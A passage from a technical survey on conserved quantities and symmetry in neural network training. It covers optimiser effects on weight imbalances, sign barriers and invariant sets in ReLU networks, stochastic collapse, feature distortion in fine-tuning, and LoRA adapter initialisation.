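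Smaller steps did not remove the difference between Adam and gradient descent. Singh used both methods to fit matrices to four sets of images recorded at many wavelengths. Even at low learning rates, the distance between Adam's solutions and those of gradient descent was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient descent solutions found with different step sizes.

Adam also changes the softmax sum. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three options, and the first is correct. The slopes for the three biases are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to zero. Their signs are −1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1, so the first Adam step lowers the sum of the biases by the learning rate. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) gives the exact change per step for optimisers of this kind and connects it to a shift in the probabilities that models assign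 to rare tokens.

**Muon**, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It changes the update so that all its nonzero singular values equal 1. This preserves the softmax sum, and in Singh's test Muon behaves like gradient descent under rotations. But it does not conserve the usual imbalance. In the two-weight network, each matrix is a single number, so apart from momentum Muon also reduces to steps that depend only on signs and conserves |w₁| − |w₂|. For larger matrices U and V, *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026) finds the counterpart

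√(UᵀU) − √(VᵀV),

where the square root of a matrix is the matrix whose square gives it back. In the limit of small steps, Muon conserves this difference once the two matrices have aligned. Noise in the gradient makes it drift if the product UVᵀ is not square, and the analysis predicts that a smaller learning rate would not slow this drift.

### Drift in a small language model

Nguyen and Montúfar measured the drift in a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The model has six layers with six attention heads each, and two of the layers use grouped-query attention. They trained it for 20,000 steps with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, without weight decay, momentum or any limit on gradient size. Like Tran and colleagues, they also tracked sums such as QᵀQ + KᵀK as a control.

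The query-key differences drifted much less than the sums. The value-output differences did too in most layers, but in the second and third layers the gap was clear only for the first 5,000 steps.

The squared learning rate multiplied by the number of steps sets the theoretical bound on drift. This product is 2 for this run and about a million times smaller for the WikiText-103 run by Tran and colleagues. The optimiser in the Shakespeare experiment was also unusually favourable to conservation. Neither experiment shows how far these quantities drift under Adam with weight decay.

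### Pretraining and fine-tuning on different time scales

Under weight decay alone, the share of a starting imbalance that remains after n steps at learning rate η is e^(−2ληn), since those steps amount to a training time of ηn. The same formula holds for the decay term in AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. The table uses plausible settings for a long pretraining run and a short fine-tune.

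| Stage | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps | Share of the starting imbalance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 500,000 | e^(−30), about 10^(−13) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | e^(−0.002), about 99.8% |

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining. If its average were half the value in the table, the remaining share would be e^(−15), still less than one part in a million. The imbalances of such a pretrained model therefore depend almost entirely on the gradients and noise of later training, not on its random starting weights. At the constant rate in the table, weight decay reduces each contribution to about a third within 17,000 steps, so the most recent part of training contributes most.

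Fine-tuning starts from these imbalances, and weight decay hardly changes them in a short run. Other causes, especially Adam, could still change them. But an Adam step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 1,000 steps can move a weight by only about 0.01, even if they all point the same way. Most weights move much less, so almost any function of them stays nearly constant.

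An imbalance that barely changes during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a conservation law. A better test would also track a quantity that is not conserved, such as ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖², as Nguyen and Montúfar did in pretraining. Another test is to halve the learning rate and double the number of steps. Under plain SGD without weight decay, this should roughly halve the drift of a conserved quantity but leave the change in other quantities about the same.

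## Changes that training cannot make

A conserved quantity often leaves a network free to learn any function. The two-weight network, for instance, went from multiplying by 3 to multiplying by −3 while its imbalance stayed the same. But symmetry can block changes to a network's internal structure. Training can never change the sign of some output weights, and it may be unable to make units differ once they have become identical, or to move a unit's weights away from zero once all of them have reached it.

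### Output weights with a frozen sign

Take a hidden ReLU unit with two inputs, one output and no bias. Its incoming weights are (0.6, 0.8) and its outgoing weight is 2, so its imbalance is 1 − 4 = −3. Gradient flow conserves this number, which means that at every later time

w_out² = ‖w_in‖² + 3.

The right-hand side is never less than 3, so the outgoing weight is never smaller than √3, about 1.73. The weight would have to pass through zero to become negative, so it stays positive whatever the data. Since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, this unit can raise the network's output but never lower it.

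If the outgoing weight were 0.5, the imbalance would be 0.75 and the weight could pass through zero. Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that the sign also cannot change if the imbalance is exactly zero. To change sign, the weight would have to pass through a point where all the unit's weights are zero, which gradient flow cannot reach in finite time.

*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) applies this to a whole network with one hidden layer, several inputs and a single output. If n of its units have negative imbalances, the weight settings with the same conserved quantities form 2ⁿ separate pieces, one for each combination of signs of those units' output weights. Gradient flow stays in the piece where it starts, even if the best solution lies in another. Reordering and rescaling the units can turn one piece into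 any other with the same number of positive weights among those n, so there are only n + 1 different cases. With ten such units, the 1,024 pieces reduce to 11 cases.

A frozen sign does not always restrict what a network can compute. In the two-weight network with an imbalance of 3, w₁ can never change sign, but w₂ can, so their product can still take any value. If a ReLU unit's output weight's sign is frozen, however, the unit's contribution can never change sign, because its incoming weights cannot make its output negative.

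Nurisso and colleagues demonstrated the barrier with two hidden units and the target −(x₁ + x₂), for inputs between 0 and 1. The network needs at least one negative output weight to fit this target, but both output weights started positive. When both imbalances were −0.1, training stalled at a poor approximation. When one was +0.1, that unit's output weight changed sign and the network learned the target. The learning rate was 0.01, small enough that the imbalances changed by less than 1%.

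They also trained networks with two to nine hidden units to classify breast tumours, with 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss was lower when more units had positive imbalances, and it depended on the number of such units rather than their share of the layer.

Standard ways of choosing random starting weights rarely cause this problem in wide networks. With Kaiming initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, the squares of a unit's incoming weights add up to 2 on average. In a layer of 1,000 units, the square of a single outgoing weight averages 0.002. With many inputs, nearly every imbalance is therefore positive.

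### Why the barrier needs a bottleneck

Suppose the unit with imbalance −3 has two outgoing weights instead of one. Together they form a vector that can never be shorter than √3 but can rotate, for example from (2, 0) through (0, 2) to (−2, 0), so each weight can change sign. In a network with one hidden layer and more than one input and output, the reachable set is always a single piece. With a single input, a unit's incoming weight cannot change sign if the imbalance is positive.

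*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to feedforward ReLU networks with any pattern of connections. It proved that a barrier requires a bottleneck, a hidden unit with only one incoming or only one outgoing connection. In a fully connected network with more than one unit in each hidden layer, bottlenecks occur only next to a single input or a single output. A single output is common in networks that predict one number or choose between two classes.

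In less regular networks, a barrier can depend on a whole group of units. Suppose a group's only outgoing weight is w. When we add up the imbalances of its units, each weight inside the group cancels because it counts once as incoming and once as outgoing. The result is the sum of the squared weights entering the group, minus w². If this result is negative, w cannot reach zero.

In an experiment with three hidden units, the last unit had an imbalance of 3, which by itself seemed to allow its output weight to change sign. But the three units' imbalances added up to −1, and the network failed to learn −(x₁ + x₂). Raising one starting weight from 1 to √3 made the sum +1, and the network then learned the function.

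This kind of barrier does not apply to the individual SwiGLU units of a large language model. The imbalance that Tran and colleagues found for each unit compares two weight vectors. In Llama 3 8B, both vectors have 4,096 entries, so either can rotate to any direction.

### Identical units and zero units

Discrete symmetries have no generator, so they do not produce conserved quantities as continuous ones do, but they can still restrict training. If two units in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, they respond identically to every input and affect the output identically, so they receive identical gradients. Each training step then changes them in the same way, and they stay identical.

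Training also cannot change a unit whose weights and bias are all zero. Its incoming weights receive no gradient because the outgoing weights are zero, and its outgoing weights receive none because the unit outputs zero. This holds for ReLU, GELU, SiLU and any other activation that maps zero to zero.

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of weight settings an invariant set if SGD, once inside it, never leaves, whatever the learning rate or batch size. A fully connected layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 invariant sets in which one particular unit's weights are all zero, and 499,500 in which two particular units have identical weights.

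Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, traced these traps to mirror symmetries. Suppose that reflecting the weights in some plane leaves the loss unchanged, and let s be the signed distance from the plane. The loss is the same at s and −s, so its slope perpendicular to the plane must be zero at s = 0. The gradient there lies within the plane and cannot push the weights off it. For example, swapping the weights of two units in the same layer is a reflection, and its plane consists of all settings in which the two units have identical weights. The loss on each example has the same symmetry, so training on random batches does not move the weights off the plane either.

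A continuous symmetry creates traps of this kind only if it includes reflections, as the invertible-matrix symmetry of attention does. Suppose that the query matrix Q and the key matrix K share a direction n for which Qn = 0 and Kn = 0. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to QKᵀ, the gradients for Q and K are GK and GᵀQ. Both gradients also map n to zero, so gradient descent never restores the missing direction. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists no such trap for the shift symmetry of the softmax or the scaling symmetry of normalisation layers.

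SwiGLU units can also get stuck. Each unit multiplies a gate, a linear value and its outgoing weights. If the weights for any two of these three factors are zero, every gradient contains a zero factor, so none of the unit's weights can change.

### How training gets close to these sets

Random starting weights almost never lie exactly in one of these sets, so the sets matter in practice only if training moves the weights towards them.

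Weight decay can pull the weights in. Suppose the two-weight network has to output y for x = 1, with a decay strength of λ. For a given product c = w₁·w₂, the smallest possible value of w₁² + w₂² is 2|c|, so training in effect minimises

½(c − y)² + λ|c|.

If y is 3 and λ is 0.1, the best product is 2.9. But if y is 0.05, the best product is 0 and both weights shrink towards zero, so weight decay removes a connection whose signal in the data is too weak. Ziyin proved a general version of this: for every mirror symmetry, under a mild smoothness condition, all minima lie on the mirror once weight decay is strong enough. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, units in the second-to-last layer formed blocks with nearly the same responses when training used weight decay, but rarely did so without it.

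The required strength may be more than developers use. In tests on the breast-tumour data, Nurisso and colleagues found in 2026 that a penalty designed to disconnect units could cut off about 18 of 20 hidden units, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights had a similar effect. A penalty on the squared size of the weights, the usual form of weight decay, left all 20 active.

Random batches can also draw a network's weights toward an invariant set, an effect Chen and colleagues call stochastic collapse. Near the set, each training step multiplies the weights' distance from it by a random factor. Suppose this factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical distance has fallen to about 0.5% of its starting value, even though the average factor is 1.05. The weights can therefore approach the set even if moving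 away from it would lower the average loss.

For one direction of movement, Chen and colleagues proved that the set attracts the weights if

L″ + ½D″ > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at the set, and D″ measures how fast the gradient noise grows with distance from it. The noise term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. For a single unit with noisy labels, the condition compares noise with signal. In the two-weight network with a learning rate of 0.01, a target that averages 3 would need random fluctuations of about 25 to cause collapse, while for an average of 0.05 fluctuations of about 3 would be enough.

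Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 image classifiers, using GELU instead of ReLU to avoid the extra rescaling symmetry. After training, several layers contained large groups of units with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, but the effect of batch size was less consistent. Training longer at a high learning rate also left fewer distinct units and improved test accuracy once the learning rate was lowered. Collapse can therefore help with the current task by removing units that would otherwise fit noise.

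### Can later training bring the units back?

A network trained on many tasks one after another can become worse at learning new ones than a fresh network of the same design. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, since the network may still perform well on its old tasks.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, propose that invariant sets are responsible. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, doubled its width by copying every hidden unit, and continued training for 500 more passes through the data. The copies stayed together under both SGD and Adam. Adding independent random noise to each weight's gradient separated them. In fully connected networks, a single step with noise 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start the separation. Dropout, which turns off random units during training,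 also separated the copies. A small vision transformer left the invariant set after a slight disturbance but did not move far from it.

The same trap may cause loss of plasticity in ordinary training, but this is less certain. Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of image network on a sequence of 40 tasks, each using five classes from Tiny ImageNet. Dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell. But the researchers counted two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their responses exceeded 0.95, and a unit as dead if it was silent on more than 95% of examples. Such units are only near an invariant set, where the theorem does not rule out escape. The increase could also be a symptom of some other problem.

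Ziyin's experiment gives more direct evidence of a cause, though only in a very simple model. An ordinary linear regression kept its ability to learn new tasks. When Ziyin wrote each weight as a product of two parameters, which adds a rescaling symmetry, the model lost this ability. It kept the ability when Ziyin either added small fixed random numbers to the weights, which breaks the symmetry, or added noise to the gradients.

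Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network for 2.5 million examples on a target that kept changing. Under plain SGD, its features became less varied and its error rose. They then switched to continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces the least useful units with new ones, and both trends reversed. Each new unit has random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it does not affect the output at first but can still learn. LoRA usually starts in the same way, with one of its two matrices random and the other zero; if both were zero, it could never learn.

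Near an invariant set, ordinary training may also escape, but slowly. Suppose the weights of the two-weight network have shrunk to almost nothing, and fine-tuning then sets a target of 3. With gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, the time they need to grow back to 1 depends on how far they had shrunk:

| Size of both weights at the start of fine-tuning | Steps to reach 1 |
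|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 90 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 500 |
| 10⁻¹² | almost 1,000 |
| 0 | never |

A short fine-tuning run could end before such a connection comes back. Adam restores it much faster because it scales up small gradients. Its first step moves both weights from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.01. Adam does not speed up the separation of nearly identical units in the same way, because it rescales each unit's gradient rather than the small difference between the two gradients.

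### Which constraints survive real training

The table shows which of these constraints still hold when training departs from gradient flow.

| Constraint | Weight decay | Finite steps and random batches | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output weight cannot change sign | Holds, but the weight can get closer to zero | Weakens with each step | Not guaranteed |
| Identical units stay identical | Holds | Holds | Holds |
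| Zero units stay zero | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A direction missing from both Q and K stays missing | Holds | Holds | Holds only for some directions |

With weight decay alone, the equation for the earlier unit becomes w_out² = ‖w_in‖² + 3e^(−2λt). The right-hand side is positive at every finite time, so w_out still cannot change sign, but the gap around zero that it cannot enter shrinks.

Finite steps wear the barrier down. For a ReLU unit in a network with one hidden layer and a single output, the gradients have the form g_in = w_out·v and g_out = w_in·v for some vector v that depends on the data. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the imbalance by

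η²·(w_out²·‖v‖² − (w_in·v)²).

If the imbalance is negative, |w_out| is larger than ‖w_in‖, so this change is positive unless v is zero. Every step then moves the imbalance towards the range in which the sign can change. At small learning rates, reaching that range may take longer than the whole of training, as in the two-unit experiment.

Adam can take the outgoing weight below the lower limit of √3 (about 1.73). Suppose the same unit is trained to output 0 for the input (1, 1), and the optimiser uses only the signs of the gradients, with steps of 0.1. After five steps, the incoming weights are (0.1, 0.3) and the outgoing weight is 1.5.

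**Identical and zero units.** Training cannot separate two identical units or change a unit whose weights are all zero, because every step changes both copies equally and leaves zero weights at zero. With momentum or Adam, the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients must also match for the two copies, or be zero for a zero unit. Joudaki and colleagues name weight decay as a possible exception, but it shrinks two exact copies by the same factor and so cannot separate them. Their theorem also covers copies whose individual weights may differ as long as certain sums are equal, and some forms of decay could be an exception for those.

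**Missing directions in attention.** Suppose the first column is exactly twice the second in both Q and K. The gradients of the two columns also differ by a factor of two, so gradient descent preserves the ratio. Adam breaks it by moving both columns by about the same amount. But if a column is zero in both matrices, Adam leaves it at zero.

The traps for identical and zero units apply in principle to language models of any size. Whether they limit fine-tuning depends on how close pretrained units come to being identical or zero. Chen and colleagues and Joudaki and colleagues did not measure this, because they used image classifiers and small networks. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues examined two pretrained image transformers, with about 80 million and 300 million weights. The two models' attention layers were about equally close to symmetric settings, but the researchers did not test whether this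 closeness hindered later learning.

Even an exact trap may have little effect on what a large model can learn. Two identical units act as one unit with doubled outgoing weights, so the layer behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has thousands of other units that can still change. The trap prevents the model from learning a new behaviour only if the remaining units cannot produce it.

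## How conserved quantities shape what fine-tuning learns

Fine-tuning data rarely determine everything a model does. Many weight settings fit the data, and a conserved quantity can determine which one training reaches. Two models that start with the same function but different values of that quantity can therefore fit the same new data and still end with different functions.

### Same function, same data, different results

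Take a model with two inputs, one hidden unit and no activation:

f(x) = v·(b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂)

Suppose all three weights start at 1, so that the output is x₁ + x₂, and gradient flow fine-tunes the network on one example, the input (1, 0) with a target of 4. The output for this input is v·b₁, which doesn't depend on b₂, so b₂ stays at 1. Gradient flow conserves b₁² + b₂² − v² in this architecture. Since b₂ is fixed, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 0, and training ends at v = b₁ = 2.

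The output for (0, 1) is v·b₂, which has risen from 1 to 2. The fine-tuning data did not include this input, and b₂, the weight on x₂, did not change. The output rose because fine-tuning changed v, the outgoing weight that both inputs share. In the linear model discussed earlier, which has no second layer, the output for (0, 1) could not change while the weight on x₂ stayed fixed.

The result also depends on the starting imbalance. The three models in the table all compute x₁ + x₂ before fine-tuning and output 4 for (1, 0) afterwards.

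| Starting weights (v, b₁, b₂) | v² − b₁² | Final v and b₁ | Final output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.75 | 2.51 and 1.59 | 1.25 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | −3.75 | 1.59 and 2.51 | 3.19 |

The product v·b₁ has to quadruple, and the smaller of the two weights grows by the larger factor. If v starts much larger than b₁, nearly all the growth is in b₁, and the output for (0, 1) stays close to 1. If b₁ starts much larger, nearly all the growth is in v, and the output for (0, 1) rises to almost 4. The first result is better if the new task is to compute 4x₁ + x₂, and the second is better if it is to compute 4x₁ + 4x₂.

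### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied the second case, in which pretraining has already found the right features (the outputs of the hidden layers). They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the head (the last layer, which turns the features into an answer).

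Suppose the correct function in the small example is 4x₁ + 4x₂. The pretrained feature x₁ + x₂ is then already correct, and only the head needs to change. Linear probing from (1, 1, 1) gives v = 4, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning stops at v = b₁ = 2 and outputs 2 for (0, 1) instead of 4. Stopping at another time would not help, because the output for (0, 1) is right only if v = 4. The conserved quantity would then make b₁ equal to 4 too, and the output for (1, 0) would be 16.

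The general proof uses the same argument. The network is f(x) = vᵀBx, where B computes several features and v is the head. The training inputs span only part of the input space. Training is gradient flow on squared error, and it conserves the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ. Suppose that at some moment the network is almost right on all inputs, including those outside the span of the training inputs.

1. For inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs, the features Bx have not changed. The outputs for these inputs can be right only if v is close to the ideal head v\*.
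2. The diagonal of the conserved matrix gives ‖B‖² = ‖B₀‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖v₀‖², where the subscript 0 marks starting values. B therefore cannot have grown very large. Together with the first step, this implies that ‖Bᵀv\*‖ is close to its starting value.
3. Multiplying the conserved matrix by v\* on both sides shows that (v·v\*)² − ‖Bᵀv\*‖² is constant. Since its second term has hardly changed, neither has the first. The starting head must already have matched v\* about as well as the final one does.

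A random or zero head generally does not match v\*, so the network cannot be nearly correct on all inputs at any point in fine-tuning. The second step of the published proof uses v\* where the conserved matrix gives the current head v. The two are close but not equal, and the bound from the first step should be enough to fix this error. The third step needs the exact coupling between the layers, so the proof does not apply to Adam or momentum.

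The theory suggests training the head alone first and then fine-tuning everything as a remedy. In the small example, the first step sets v to 4 and brings the loss to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on pretrained image classifiers. In one case they trained on satellite images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe. The table gives accuracy averaged over six datasets for familiar data and ten for shifted data.

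| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing lost its advantage on shifted data when the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor, as the theory predicts.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On a dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only by about 11%. In the linear model, the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data do not move, so real shifted images evidently have much in common with the training images. Probing first reduced both movements to about 0.001. The experiments did not track vvᵀ − BBᵀ, so they test the theory's predictions about accuracy and features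 but not conservation itself.

### Lazy and rich learning

Researchers call learning lazy if it leaves the internal features almost fixed and only changes how the network combines them. They call it rich if it reshapes the features to suit the task. The learning speed of the two-weight network shows how its imbalance Q can decide between them. If p is the product of the two weights and y is the target, this speed is, as derived earlier,

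dp/dt = (y − p)·√(Q² + 4p²).

Suppose p starts at 0.01 and has to reach 3. If Q = 15, the square root rises only from 15.0 to 16.2, so the network responds to errors in almost the same way throughout, as a linear model with fixed features would. This is called lazy learning. If Q = 0, the square root rises from 0.02 to 6, a factor of 300, so the network learns faster the more it has learned, which is typical of rich learning.

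The difference affects the solution when a network has several such products. Take f(x) = β₁·x₁ + β₂·x₂, where each coefficient β is a product of two weights, and train on the input (1, 0.5) with a target of 1. If both products have the same large imbalance, the coefficients grow in proportion to their inputs and end near (0.8, 0.4). If both products are balanced and start at 0.0001, β₁ soon becomes much larger than β₂, and the coefficients end at about (0.995, 0.01). Lazy learning here finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while rich learning finds one with few active features, which generalises better if the true function also has few.

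### How pretraining changes the cost of a feature

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended this analysis to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. They used diagonal linear networks, in which each input has a separate coefficient made of two pathways:

β = w⁺·v⁺ − w⁻·v⁻

The w's are hidden weights and the v's are output weights. Both pathways start with the same weights w and v, so β starts at 0 without the weights being stuck at zero. Four weights produce one coefficient, and gradient flow conserves three independent quantities: the imbalance of each pathway and the combination w⁺w⁻ + v⁺v⁻. Two numbers describe the starting point:

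- the absolute scale, c = w² + v²;
- the relative scale, λ = (w² − v²)/c, which runs from −1 if only the output weights are nonzero to 1 if only the hidden weights are.

During pretraining, β changes at the rate −2g·√(c² + β²), where g is the slope of the loss with respect to β. Learning is lazy when c is large, because all coefficients are then equally responsive, and rich when c is small. The relative scale does not appear in this equation and has no effect on the function that pretraining learns. But it affects the individual weights that store this function, and fine-tuning starts from those weights.

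Before fine-tuning, the researchers add the two hidden weights for each input and give both pathways the sum. They then set every output weight to a common value γ. This resets the function to zero, so only the hidden weights carry information from pretraining. If pretraining ended with a coefficient β_pre, the absolute scale for fine-tuning becomes

s = c·(1 + λ)·(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)) + γ².

Their Theorem 4.1 states which solution fine-tuning then reaches. Of all the coefficients that fit the new data exactly, gradient flow finds those with the lowest total penalty, where a coefficient of size β adds

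q(β) = (s/2)·[1 − √(1 + β²/s²) + (β/s)·arcsinh(β/s)].

(The printed theorem halves the γ² term, but the version here follows its proof.) The second derivative of q is 1 divided by the learning speed 2√(s² + β²), so the penalty for changing a coefficient is smaller when that coefficient learns quickly.

The table gives some values for c = 0.01 and γ = 0. Only ratios of costs matter, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change which solution has the lowest cost.

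| λ | Cost of a coefficient of 1 if β_pre was 1 | Cost if β_pre was 0 | Effect on the first cost of doubling the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.48 | × 3.8 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | × 3.5 |
| −0.99 | 2.15 | 4.11 | × 2.3 |

At λ = 0, the penalty on a new feature is about eight times the penalty on one that pretraining already used, so fine-tuning tends to reuse old features. At λ = −0.99, it is only about twice as large. The last column measures how rich the learning is. A factor of 4 would mean that the penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, as in lazy learning. A factor of 2 would mean that it grows in proportion to the coefficient's size, which favours solutions with few features.

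Anguita and colleagues proved that no starting scale maximizes both the preference for old features and the preference for few features. They describe three extreme regimes and a compromise.

| Regime | Penalty | Where it occurs | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, ignores pretraining | Sum of \|β\| | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Few features, all new |
| Lazy, reuses pretraining | Sum of β²/\|β_pre\| | c near 0, λ near 1 | The same features as pretraining |
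| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Sum of β² | Large c or γ | None of the three tasks compared |
| Rich, reuses pretraining | In between | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | A small subset of the pretrained features |

Simulations with 5,000 inputs, a tenth of them active in pretraining, agreed with the predicted errors.

But the role of λ depends heavily on the reset. By the paper's formulas, pretraining a coefficient to 1 with λ = −0.99 and c = 0.01 leaves hidden weights of about 0.75 and −0.65, and output weights of nearly the same sizes. The reset adds the hidden weights, which almost cancel, so fine-tuning starts from 0.10. At λ = 0, the hidden weights are about 1 and 0.005, which add up to 1.005. If the reset instead kept the two hidden weights separate and only set the output weights to zero, this coefficient would start fine-tuning at nearly the same speed in both cases, because the squares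 of the hidden weights sum to 0.99 and 1.00. Anguita and colleagues attribute the effect of a negative λ to a hidden layer that remains comparatively small after pretraining. That is true for features that pretraining did not use, but at this small c, the effect on a feature it did use comes from adding the two pathways, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

### Tests on image networks and transformers

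Anguita and colleagues then looked for the same effects in ResNet-18. They pretrained it on 49,000 small images from 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on varying numbers of images from the other two classes. To imitate a negative λ, they multiplied the starting weights of all but the last stages by a factor κ below 1.

A smaller κ improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though accuracy did not always follow the order of the κ values. Larger starting weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. Shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped with an intermediate number of examples. The paper reports these accuracies only as curves. The benefit of a small κ persisted with fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and, slightly weaker, with Adam and weight decay. After fine-tuning, the last layer's responses varied along fewer directions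 than before, and nearly all of these directions came from pretraining, as predicted for the rich regime that reuses features.

These results fit the theory, but they do not show that the imbalance is the cause. ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, and shorter weight vectors before a normalisation layer change direction faster at first, as described earlier. A smaller κ might therefore help by raising the effective learning rate of the early layers. The paper lists batch normalisation as one difference between its theory and its experiments, but does not separate the two explanations.

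In the transformer test, the researchers trained a model with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic rather than images. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Pretraining lasted a million steps and covered addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning lasted 32,000 steps and used nine moduli: the three from pretraining, three that share prime factors with them (55, 87 and 97) and three that do not (49, 127 and 169). The paper describes the fine-tuning task as addition in its text but as multiplication in the results caption.

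The researchers multiplied the starting weights of the embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a vector, by κ. Across 25 random starts per setting, smaller values of κ generally gave a lower error after fine-tuning. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder. The optimiser was Adam without weight decay, so the imbalances could drift from the first step. The experiment shows that the starting scale can influence fine-tuning a million steps later, but not that it does so through a conserved quantity. Large language models are usually trained with weight decay, which erases almost all of the starting imbalance over a long pretraining run.

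### Fine-tuning without a reset

Developers often keep the pretrained function and continue training from it. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion analysed this case in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), using a simpler network where each coefficient is a single product β = u·v. Gradient flow conserves u² − v² for each input. They gave every input the same small imbalance and let it approach zero without changing the pretrained coefficients.

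In this limit, the penalty is |β| for a feature that pretraining did not use and zero for one it did, whatever the new size of the coefficient, as long as its sign stays the same. If the sign changes, the same formula gives a penalty of 2|β|. To change sign, the coefficient must pass through zero, where both weights of a nearly balanced product are tiny and learning almost stops.

So pretraining biases fine-tuning towards useful features and their signs, but not towards particular sizes. In the analysis with the reset, the penalty for reusing a feature depended on how large its coefficient had been, not on its sign. The same kind of conserved quantity leads to different solutions depending on what the developer does to the weights before fine-tuning.

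Declèves and colleagues also worked out how much pretraining reduces the data needed. Suppose the new task uses s of d possible features, and pretraining has found all but m of those s, with the right signs and no irrelevant features. Without noise, on the order of s + m·log d examples are then enough for exact recovery. With 10,000 possible features, 50 relevant ones and 5 still to find, the expression is about 96, compared with about 265 for the usual rate without pretraining, s·log(d/s), ignoring constant factors in both. With noisy labels, fine-tuning has to stop early. Under further conditions on the data and signal strength, the limiting path corrects wrong signs and finds the missing features before it adds any new irrelevant ones.

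### The imbalance of a LoRA adapter

LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. As with any two matrices in a row, gradient flow conserves

BᵀB − AAᵀ.

For an adapter of rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, this matrix has 36 independent entries. Whoever sets up the adapter chooses their values, and pretraining has no influence on them because the adapter does not exist until fine-tuning begins.

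The usual choice is B = 0 and a random A₀. At every later time under gradient flow,

AAᵀ = A₀A₀ᵀ + BᵀB.

A can therefore grow but never shrink, and the two factors can never become balanced (BᵀB = AAᵀ). Starting with A = 0 and a random B reverses the sign of the conserved matrix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the two initializations as having charges of opposite sign and cites earlier findings that they train differently.

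While B is still zero, A receives no gradient, and the adapted matrix changes at the rate −G·A₀ᵀA₀, where G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. LoRA therefore uses only the part of G that lies along the few random directions in A₀. According to *LoRA-GA²* (2026), −G·A₀ᵀA₀ remains the leading term in the rate of change for a short time after both factors have begun to move.

We can see how the size of A₀ matters in a linear model with two inputs. We add the adapter b·(a₁, a₂), starting with b = 0 and a₁ = a₂, and fine-tune the model to raise its output for (1, 0) by 3.

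| Starting value of a₁ and a₂ | Final b | Change in the output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

Full fine-tuning of the linear model's two weights would leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged. With a large A₀, the adapter keeps its random starting direction, so training also changes the output for (0, 1), even though that input is not in the data. With a small A₀, the adapter learns its direction from the data, and the output for (0, 1) changes little. In practice, the entries of A₀ have random signs, so the sign of this unintended change is random too.

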